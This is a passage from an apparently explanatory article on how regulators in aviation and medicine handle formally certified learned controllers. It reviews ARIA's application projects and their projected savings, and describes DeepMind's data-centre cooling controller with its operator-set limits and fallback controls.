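Aviation regulators generally expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The certificate that Kong and colleagues found for the XV-15 allows one failed transition in 20, so it is far from useful to regulators.

Developers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and then test the code. A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proofs replace some of the tests, so regulators can already give credit for proofs. Tracing the requirements is the difficult part for a neural network, because no particular group of weights implements any one of them.

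In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks developers for evidence about the training data, the training process and the network's behaviour on new inputs, and treats formal methods as one possible source. It left more autonomous systems, such as the controllers ARIA had in mind, for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. A certified controller stays fixed, which makes it easier to assess.

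Since December 2024, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration has described how manufacturers of AI-based medical devices can get advance approval for planned changes, along with the tests that each change has to pass. Operators who refit their environment model every month would need a similar process for approving new certificates.

None of these documents requires a proof that a learned controller is safe, and a valid certificate wouldn't be enough for approval under any of them. ARIA lists this among the problems it still has to solve, and points out that a regulator who didn't produce the proof needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system being sold.

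### Savings so far

The economic case rests almost entirely on projections. ARIA looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year "in mature deployment". The Oxford announcement says small changes in how people use their devices could free up as much energy as several big power plants. That is an estimate for flexible demand, and conventional software could free up some of that energy without a learned controller or a certificate.

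ARIA's application teams have mostly done preparatory work. The SAGEflex team set out to write safety specifications, test problems and a software platform. Another Oxford team planned to use probabilistic models to check AI that manages business processes. A third group, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA says the group is now working with industrial partners on systems to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time, but gives no figures for savings.

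No learned controller in commercial service seems to rely for its safety on a certificate of the kind ARIA described. Ammann cites formally verified flight-control software that was tested on a piloted helicopter and that expert attackers couldn't break, but people wrote that software by hand. Researchers made the collision-avoidance networks used in many verification tests as compact substitutes for the large tables of numbers that the real system was designed to use.

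Uncertified learned controllers have produced measured savings. In 2018 DeepMind reported that one was running the cooling in several Google data centres and cutting its energy use by about 30% on average. The system compared each action with a list of limits written by the operators, a local control system checked it again, and the ordinary automatic controls could take over at any time. The engineers also kept the controller within a narrower range than necessary, which gave up some of the savings. A data centre can fall back on its old cooling controls within minutes, so a certificate would have added little. It would be more useful on a grid that has lost a major line, where going back to the old controls may not prevent a blackout.
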